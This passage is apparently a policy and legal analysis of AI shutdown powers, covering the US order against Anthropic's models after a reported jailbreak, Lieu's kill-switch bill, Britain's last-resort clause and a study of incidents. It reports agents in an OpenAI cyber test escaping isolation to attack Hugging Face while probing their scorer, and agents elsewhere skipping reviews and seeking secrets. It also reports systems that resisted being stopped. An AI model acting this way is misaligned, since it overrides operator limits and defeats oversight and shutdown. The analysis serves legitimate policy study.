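Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, concerns exports for military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

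Neither provision fits easily. A British government laboratory that tests AI models also lost access, though it is not a military intelligence user in a hostile country. Lutnick answered that the models might be diverted to such users. This argument has some force, since a spy can open an account from anywhere, but it would also let the department ban almost any online service for all foreigners. The members of Congress also asked whether Lutnick had followed the public-notice and interagency process that section 4817 attaches to identifying an emerging technology.

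Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that "is informed" letters, unlike licences, don't need sign-off from other departments. His answer described the bureau's practice with such letters, but the members had asked about a process written into the statute.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the *deemed-export rule*, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in Texas who gives restricted chip designs to a Dutch colleague has exported them to the Netherlands under the rule, unless the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States.

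### Whether answering a question exports anything

The deemed-export rule applies only to a "release". A person who uses Fable 5 receives text, while the model's weights stay in the data centre. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. If using a model is not a release, the department had no authority over foreign users inside the United States.

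The department's best reply is based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. The essay answers with an analogy from software. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes the object code that computers run, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from object code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a model's answer a release either. The analogy is strong as a reading of the rule's text but weaker on the facts, because Anthropic's complaints are about copying that has already happened.

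Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government. He wrote three days after the order, before its text was public, and thought that there was at least a plausible legal framework for it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling:

- The weights are the clearest case of controlled technology. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign employees, including some of the researchers it might need to fix the problem.
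- The outputs might count as technology themselves, because the regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Instructions for a cyberattack could qualify.
- Access to the running model in general is the weakest case. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software on American servers, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

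Rozenshtein thinks a blanket ban could still be a precaution against dangerous outputs if Anthropic's safeguards did not work. The legal question then depends on the disputed facts about the bypass.

The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, weakened this argument. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models by name, without mentioning particular outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. Like Rozenshtein, the essay concludes that weights are covered but that coverage of access is doubtful. The outputs theory might have supported a narrower order than the one the department wrote.

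Other laws would have served the government no better. The Biden administration had added model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which the Supreme Court had just ruled does not authorise tariffs, bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify. The export regulations similarly exempt widely disseminated software, which gives Anthropic a possible defence.

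### Two accounts of the bypass

The government has published no evidence. Its version comes mostly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whom Rozenshtein quotes. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic demonstrated a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round the model's safeguards, that made a cyber weapon operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and it refused. The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler would not confirm this and told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation.

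Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that it had received only verbal evidence. As the company understood the technique, a user asked the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass.

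According to the fuller account of 30 June, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. But every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller and older models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did not deprive Chinese intelligence of anything the Amazon researchers had found.

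Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a lot of money at stake. It also says the Commerce Department's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. That finding would be awkward for the department, since the old safeguards were the reason for the order.

A cautious official could still argue that the flaws found mattered less than the gap in the safeguards. Anthropic had itself warned how dangerous the underlying model would be without safeguards, and a technique that extracts something harmless today might extract something worse tomorrow. Anthropic replies that it had set its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the technique only got answers to requests within that margin. Outsiders could not see the Amazon report or the government's tests, which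 they would need to judge between these views.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic refused to fix or withdraw the model, as alleged. Neither of its statements mentions an earlier request to do so, and the members of Congress asked Lutnick whether anyone had made one, and when. If officials asked and Anthropic refused, an order was a natural next step. If they gave the company no evidence and no time, they held the discussion that should have come first only after issuing the order.

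A jailbreak of Fable 5 also does not explain the ban on Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and went only to chosen partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that one of those partners, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China, and this is the likely reason for the ban. That is a conventional export-control problem, and an ordinary "is informed" letter about that one company would have dealt with it.

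### Executive Order 14,409 and OpenAI's delay

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides, using classified tests, which models the framework covers.

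Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. A White House official later cited the order as barring such a requirement, but section 3(c) does not prohibit one, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Lutnick's letter therefore did not violate the executive order, but he could not rely on that order for authority either. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part.

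OpenAI did take part. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked it in late June to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, the first such request to an American company before a release. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and gave the government the participants' names. It sent technical experts to Washington while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, then released it to the public on 9 July. DW quotes OpenAI's objection that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

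Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had approved the model's release. A White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official was legally correct. Perez traces the delay to voluntary testing agreements between the government and AI companies, so OpenAI could have released the model at any time.

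This was an informal halt, like the Japanese prime minister's request to close Hamaoka. It cost OpenAI less, since the public had not started using GPT-5.6. OpenAI had just seen its closest competitor lose two models in an evening. Kessler told the House committee that the bureau could restrict the spread of a model whose developer ignored the voluntary path, and that companies now knew this. No court has approved this stretched use of the bureau's power, but it can still persuade companies to comply with requests.

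The administration finished its voluntary framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Keeping the tests secret is defensible because publishing them would help attackers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, thinks the government could still publish the thresholds, as it did for decades with encryption, when it published the strength at which export rules began to apply but kept its assessment methods secret.

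### A lawsuit without a judgment

Anthropic obeyed the order and did not sue. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and talks probably offered a quicker way to restore the models than litigation. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did sue. The small San Jose company builds drafting tools for lawyers on Anthropic's models and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

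Legion argued that using a model is not a release of technology and that a model's output counts as informational material. Arguments like these, that the department had exceeded its powers, were probably the only ones with a chance. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's decisions from the general statute on judicial review of agencies, so it would have been much harder to argue that Lutnick's reasons were thin. The drilling companies had won in 2010 with that kind of argument.

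The court never ruled, because Legion dropped the case after the department lifted the order (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Legion might have asked for a ruling anyway, as Sloan did after the SEC's trading suspensions had ended, but a small company that has its tools back has little reason to pay for a ruling that would mainly help others.

### What the speed cost

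Three days after the release, one letter took both models completely offline for as long as the order lasted. A new regulation would have taken months to do the same. The order worked because a single company held the weights and could cut off every user.

The department could have acted this quickly and still stated its reasons. The FAA's Administrator can ground an aircraft type just as fast and must still put findings of fact in the order. Lutnick named a risk but gave no evidence for it, and the department published none in the eighteen days the controls lasted. Only after the order did a standard for judging the bypass begin to take shape, when Anthropic started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. If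 Anthropic's comparisons are right, the Amazon finding would score low on added ability.

It is harder to judge whether the order treated Anthropic the same as other companies. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. Dyzenhaus would want a judge to demand a reason for such a difference. It was natural to suspect that the government had singled out Anthropic, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order.

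In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon had wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for criticising the government (Huamani 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). In September a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a parallel case (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Both rulings concern another department's decision, so they don't establish Lutnick's motives. The delay of GPT-5.6 is some evidence that officials were worried about powerful models generally, but OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution after its own.

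Anthropic had asked for a government power to halt models, but not the power used in this order. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Under such a statute, the department could have taken Fable 5 offline on the same Friday evening, but it would have had to show the company a test result, apply the same test to GPT-5.5 and defend the order before a judge while the model was still off.

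## Bills and laws that would authorise an AI halt in advance

In July 2026, a month after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, Representative Ted Lieu of California introduced H.R. 9917, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002 letting the US government order a developer to shut down an AI model. In Britain, members of both Houses of Parliament proposed giving ministers a comparable power. Neither proposal has become law, and the halting powers other countries have enacted are mostly narrower.

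### Which companies the American bill covers

The bill covers any AI system whose developer used computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, or a product built on one, as an online service for others. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Anyone who runs or supplies a system purely for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt.

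The revenue test may leave out new models. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so if "such technology" means that particular model, the bill would not cover its developer until 2027. Lieu probably meant revenue from all of a company's large models, and a court might well read it that way. The Department of Homeland Security could settle the question, because the bill requires it to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year.

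The department's rules would require each company to be able to stop inference, cut off every user, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely. The department must also consider requiring milder options, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. A company that neglected these duties could pay up to $2 million a day.

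### The four kinds of incident

The department could order a halt only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
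- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, and gaining access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws.

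Because the incident must already have happened, a laboratory result showing that a model could help to build a weapon would not justify an order, just as it would not under Ackerman's rule. Yet the loss-of-control category is so broad that minor misbehaviour might fit it. In the opinion article *Cyber security*, Miller reports that AI agents at his own firm, which sells AI security, changed colleagues' code and skipped required reviews, and that one tried to fetch secrets from live systems. A determined official could call each of these a change to operational rules without permission. The main safeguard is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident.

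### The order and the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary can order anything up to a full shutdown. The company must carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users what to expect and confirm that it has complied. The department then checks compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress, although the bill sets no deadline for the report.

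If the order arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday 3 May 2027, the company has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to ask the department to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. If the company files at the last minute, the department has until the following Monday to answer, and no answer counts as a refusal. The company also has until 2 July, sixty days after the department issues the order, to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

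That court could probably suspend the order while it considered the case, since the bill rules out suspension only during the petition to the department. Unlike export-control law, the bill leaves Homeland Security subject to the general statute on judicial review, so a developer could argue that the department's reasons were inadequate.

The order has no expiry date, and the bill does not say what a company must show before it may restart. If the developer repaired the fault in August, the deadline for going to court would have passed, and the bill would give it no way to demand a new decision. The bill also would not require Homeland Security to publish restart conditions for comment, as the FAA did for the 737 MAX.

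A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its models, so the maximum penalty would be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue from them. A developer earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay the penalty and still profit. For a company of that size, the Attorney General's power to ask a court to enforce the order is the more effective threat.

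The bill also excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within thirty days of discovering it. If a shutdown mechanism failed on the day of an emergency, its owner could arguably spend a month repairing it without breaking the law. That allowance makes sense for paperwork and routine maintenance, but it should not apply to an emergency order.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

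In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another set up a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. They reached the open internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the investigations Perez cites, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the program that scored their test worked.

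Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later and published its first account on 21 July. The text of Lieu's bill is dated 13 July, so he probably did not have this case in mind.

The agents' behaviour fits the loss-of-control category easily, because OpenAI did not intend them to leave the test or break into another company. But OpenAI's lawyers would have two good arguments that the bill didn't apply. One is that the breach began inside a structured test. The department could answer that the test environment was no longer controlled once the agents reached the internet, and that the attack took place on somebody else's servers. However, the bill requires a controlled environment only for red-teaming and does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could say that the test was still running.

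OpenAI's other argument is that the bill does not cover an unreleased model. The bill defines a covered company by the technology it sells to others, and nobody was buying this model. The department would reply that ChatGPT makes OpenAI a covered company, and that the bill therefore covers all its large systems. If a court accepted both of the department's replies, the order would be lawful, but an official with a few hours to decide could not count on that.

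California's SB 53, which requires developers to report serious incidents, has a better exclusion. The law covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls, unless this happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". A test of hacking skill is not designed to make agents escape, so the exclusion would not apply to an escape during one. This matters for developers other than OpenAI. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, notes that some of Anthropic's models also reached live systems during tests, because a misconfiguration had left the test environments connected to the internet.

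Even with better wording, an order could not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. For four days nobody knew which company should receive one, and the bill gives a developer fifteen days to report an incident after learning of it. An order would have been more useful afterwards, to make OpenAI preserve its records and keep the model switched off until it had secured its test environment.

### The bypass behind the June order

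The jailbreak that led to the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic was not a covered incident. Fable 5 did not resist a shutdown or hide anything, and nobody has reported deaths or damage. The department might have argued that writing an exploit was a goal Anthropic did not intend, but the model was doing what its user asked, and the loss-of-control examples all concern a system that acts against instructions.

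If a criminal had used the same jailbreak to cause $100 million of damage, the second category would probably have covered it. The bill therefore applies to misuse only after a disaster, although the government said in June that it wanted to prevent one. The bill also does not make its procedure the only way to halt a model, so the Commerce Department could still send a letter like the one it sent to Anthropic. Officials would have a reason to prefer a letter whenever they could not prove a covered incident.

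### Britain's last-resort clause

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules on protecting essential digital systems. Eleven other MPs signed it, including Conservatives and a member of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party. According to UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), the clause would let ministers make regulations allowing the Secretary of State to shut down a data centre, or an AI system that a data centre makes available to many people in Britain or to essential services. No one could order a halt under the clause until ministers had made those regulations.

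The Secretary of State would need "reasonable grounds to believe" that something had compromised an important network, that the use or operation of AI had contributed, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk means a reasonable likelihood of severe consequences, such as large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or harm to human life. British judges now follow Lord Atkin's view in *Liversidge v. Anderson*, so the minister's own belief would not be enough.

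Sobel's trigger is broader than Lieu's because it covers people who use AI to attack a network as well as AI systems that act on their own, but narrower because it requires a risk of catastrophe in every case. The June bypass would not have met it, since nobody had used the technique to compromise a network. The Hugging Face breach would not have met it either, because the public had no access to the model. A later version in the House of Lords closed that gap by including any AI system "operating from data centres", although the minister would still have had to show a catastrophic risk.

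Within seven days of an order, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and try to arrange a debate in each House. Data-centre operators would need secure channels for receiving an order and would have to hold regular drills, the kind of rehearsal Holmes recommends. Before restarting, a data centre would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The clause has no expiry date, but unlike the American bill it sets out what an operator must do to reopen.

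Under the clause, an operator could ask the High Court to cancel or change the requirements and order compensation, but only if officials had stepped in, for instance by closing its premises, because they suspected it of breaking the regulations. An operator that obeyed the original order would have to seek ordinary judicial review, which seldom brings damages in England. Cooperating would therefore weaken a company's claim, as EnBW found in Germany.

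### What happened to the clause

The House of Commons debated NC12 with many other amendments on 16 June 2026, four days after the order against Anthropic. Westminster Brief's transcript, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), shows that the chair of the science committee cited the loss of Fable 5 as an example of Britain's exposure to foreign decisions. MPs voted on three amendments but not on NC12, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The bill then went to the Lords without the clause.

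Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived it there with Baroness Kidron and Baroness Harding. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that their version added duties for AI companies as well as data-centre operators, with prison terms of up to two years. It also shows that they inserted a subsection without correcting later cross-references, so the duty to give written notice mistakenly pointed to the sentencing provision. In a separate clause, Clement-Jones proposed that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, should set standards for frontier systems and be able to suspend those that failed them. Because that power would have depended on a test, it would have come closer to what Amodei had asked for in June than either shutdown proposal.

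The UK government rejected the kill switch on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people from developing or misusing them abroad (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*, 2026). In October the government proposed its own clause. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticised it for giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, with sanctions for refusal.

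By late November, when the bill was back in the Commons, Miller was complaining that the clause did too little. He described it as a power to gather information after an incident in which somebody has lost "oversight or control" of an AI agent. When the science committee's chair asked the minister for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. On 30 November, the government was still planning to pass the bill, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

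### Powers already in force

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean statutes, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. If a licensee alters a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the Californian act requires the developer to revoke the licence within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

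Three of the seven instruments provide for stopping an AI system while it is running, and the other four suspend a service or restrict its use. Perez found no instrument that fully sets out who coordinates a halt, what the company must preserve and when it may restart. The total of seven depends partly on how he counts. He includes Korea's newer AI statute, for example, because obeying an order to end a violation might require a company to stop providing its system.

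The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but the organisation using the system decides whether to press it, and no public authority may do so. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. National authorities can order a company to withdraw or recall a system that breaks the rules, generally within fifteen working days, and they can act against a system that follows the rules but is still dangerous.

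For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the European Commission can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores the request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power covers models on the European market, so it would have applied to Fable 5 but not to an unreleased model in a test. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself which risks are unacceptable.

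South Korea's trigger is the simplest. Under a 2020 provision, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and they must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. The agency head need not wait for an incident. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might order a company to use one that doesn't exist. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government, with no dedicated staff or procedure, would work in an emergency.

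Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the closest to a complete scheme. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension.

| Power | Trigger | What it can stop | Restart condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 (proposed) | One of four kinds of incident has occurred | A large commercial AI system | None |
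| UK last-resort clause (rejected) | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a compromise with catastrophic risk | A data centre or widely used AI system | Incident report and preventive measures |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission considers it necessary and appropriate | A model's availability in the EU | None |
| Korea, 2020 provision | Imminent harm to life or body | An information service that uses AI | None |
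| Vietnam, AI law | Serious incident | An AI system in operation | None |

### Whether a shutdown power would work

The British government's objection is correct about models that run abroad. Smith points out that Britain has no developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones, so a minister could stop people in Britain from using a model without stopping the model itself. But supporters of the last-resort clause wanted to halt a particular system during an attack. If an agent running in a London data centre were disabling hospital computers, closing the data centre would help, even if the same model kept running in California. Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*.

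A shutdown may also cause more damage than the incident. The TechRadar article argues that a large organisation runs thousands of models and agents through shared suppliers, so stopping everything to control one agent would halt the business. It recommends revoking that agent's passwords and keys instead. This is usually the better first step, and Lieu's bill allows for it by including the suspension of individual accounts and asking the department to consider backup systems. The British clause mentions only shutting down a data centre or an AI system, although regulations under it could add milder measures.

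A remote shutdown mechanism is itself an attractive target for attack. In the Commons debate that included NC12, the chair of Parliament's national security committee warned about hundreds of Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark that turned out to contain kill switches. An enemy who could fake a minister's shutdown order might similarly disable British data centres. Sobel's clause addresses this risk with secure channels and drills. Lieu's bill carries less of this risk because it leaves the controls with the developer, which already has them, and gives the government no direct connection.

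Another worry is that lawmakers will pass a kill-switch law and consider the danger dealt with. Perez's data give some reason for concern. He found 35 incidents in which an autonomous system caused harm and a means of stopping it was possible but absent, and in 30 of them the missing element was technical. Most of those 30 involved vehicles and robots and only six involved software agents, so the figure is weak evidence about frontier models. Still, for autonomous systems, the duty to build and test a means of stopping them is likely to matter more than the authority to order its use.

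The danger of pretext is greatest under the loss-of-control category, because nearly every large model sometimes disobeys an instruction. An administration that disliked a developer could pick one instance and halt its model while ignoring the same behaviour in a rival's. Lieu's bill protects against this through the report to Congress and the appeals court, but it does not require the department to give the company its findings with the order, as the FAA must. Adding that requirement would take the department very little time.

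### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution does not generally require a hearing before an emergency halt. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous strip mines at once, partly because owners could ask for temporary relief and the government had to answer within five days, as it would under Lieu's bill. But the Court also relied on the law's fairly objective test for danger, and a test based on "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" is much harder to apply consistently.

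Freedom of speech is a less settled problem, since a model produces text that people read and use in their own writing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but allowed the company to raise its users' free-speech rights. Earlier that year the Supreme Court had upheld a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court accepted the government's aim of keeping Americans' data from a foreign adversary, which was unrelated to what people said on the app.

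An order under Lieu's bill would have a similar defence if it followed a real incident, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown. The defence would fail if the evidence showed that officials had objected to the model's answers. A judge might then apply *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court held that film censors must go to court themselves and that any restraint before a ruling must be brief. Lieu's bill leaves the company to sue and doesn't limit how long the company must stay silent. Requiring the department to sue within sixty days, as the EPA must to keep a Clean Air Act order in force, would remove much of the risk of losing under *Freedman*.

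## Who may order a halt

Under Lieu's bill the Secretary of Homeland Security could order an AI halt, and the British clause would have given that power to a Secretary of State. In South Korea the head of any central government agency already has it. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it is dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The person who decides should know about the danger, be able to act in time, have no stake in the outcome and answer for the decision afterwards. No candidate meets all four criteria well, and the people who know most about a danger often have no power to stop it.

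Perez asks what people can stop, who may stop it, on what evidence and on whose knowledge. For an escalator the answers are simple. Anyone may press the red button, the evidence is in plain view, and nobody needs expertise to judge it. But at a station near Boston in February 2026, riders walked past a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

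Several parties can each stop part of an AI agent's operation. The developer can stop the model, the business using the agent can revoke its keys, and a cloud company can shut down the server running the agent's program. None of them can stop everything, and each sees only some of the evidence.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez's finding that nothing stopped the AI system in about 80% of cases comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified the other 1,400 from the same instructions and reports. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had written after previewing 200 incidents, and he personally decided the disputed cases involving agents or physical harm. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental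 to the harm, which left 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company's own decision | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody was in a position to order or carry it out. Perez judged that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in 126. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. American courts used it for years while people disputed its accuracy and racial bias, and no institution had the job of suspending it. Technology was missing when a security robot ran into a small child in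 a shopping mall, because nobody had yet built the hazard detection that would have stopped it in time.

Authority was the missing element for 92% of the economic harms but only 20% of the physical ones, so giving an official the power to order a halt would help most against economic harms such as fraudulent services.

The split between law and technology is the least certain of these results, because Perez did not measure how often the two models agreed on which element was missing. He also made it a rule to count deepfakes and similar content on platforms as legal gaps, although he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave that more weight would count many cases as technical gaps instead. When he rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which both models had agreed, he changed five.

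The 80% figure is firmer, but it describes reported harms, and a halt that prevents an accident seldom appears in a database of accidents. Only about a tenth of the incidents involved autonomous systems, and Perez found two in which a system resisted being stopped.

Companies ended more of these incidents than anyone else, probably more because they controlled the machines than because they were willing to act. The comparison below is rough, and the details of a particular law could change it.

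| Who decides | Knowledge of the danger | Speed | Independence | Accountability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government or minister | Comes from advisers | Hours | Weak | Parliament and voters |
| Specialist regulator | Good, but partly from the company | Hours to weeks | Moderate | Courts and inquiries |
| Court | Whatever the parties present | Days for an urgent order | Strong | Published reasons and appeals |
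| Legislature | General | Weeks | Mixed | Voters |
| The company | Best | Minutes, once it decides | Weakest | Shareholders and lawsuits |
| Its staff | Detailed but partial | Minutes, if they have the controls | Mixed | Their employer |
| International body | Depends on its members | Usually slow | Varies | Weak |

### Ministers and regulators

A minister can act within hours, as the Commerce Secretary did against Anthropic, but depends on advisers for the evidence. Ministers also have a political stake in halts, because a government may want to look decisive after an accident or protect an industry it has promoted. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's complaint about the June order, that the US government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent standard for using it.

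When ministers decide on halts, the public has someone to blame, but only if people know which minister is responsible. President Trump's June executive order divides AI security work among five officials without naming a lead, and Perez observes that none of the five was involved when the government halted Anthropic's models. In South Korea, each agency head can likewise assume that another will order the shutdown.

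A specialist regulator usually knows more, because it employs engineers and sees failures across a whole industry. In October 2023 California's motor vehicle department suspended the driverless permits of the robotaxi company Cruise, about three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. But a regulator learns much of what it knows from the companies it oversees, as the FAA did with Boeing's MCAS software. A regulator that approved a design must also admit its own mistake to halt it. That may partly explain why the FAA was, in Perez's account, the last of the main aviation regulators to ground the 737 MAX.

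Aviation reduces this problem by spreading expertise. In the United States a separate agency investigates crashes, and airlines have engineers who can challenge the manufacturer. A hospital or bank that uses an AI model, by contrast, cannot inspect it, and regulators are only starting to learn how. The EU has a panel of independent scientists who may warn the authorities about a dangerous model, but they cannot force a developer to give them access or require anyone to act on the warning.

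### Judges and legislators

Judges seldom gain or lose anything from a halt. They give reasons for their decisions, and a higher court can correct them. They can also question a company's engineers under oath and make the company hand over internal documents, which gives them better evidence than most ministers have. But a judge cannot order a halt until somebody sues.

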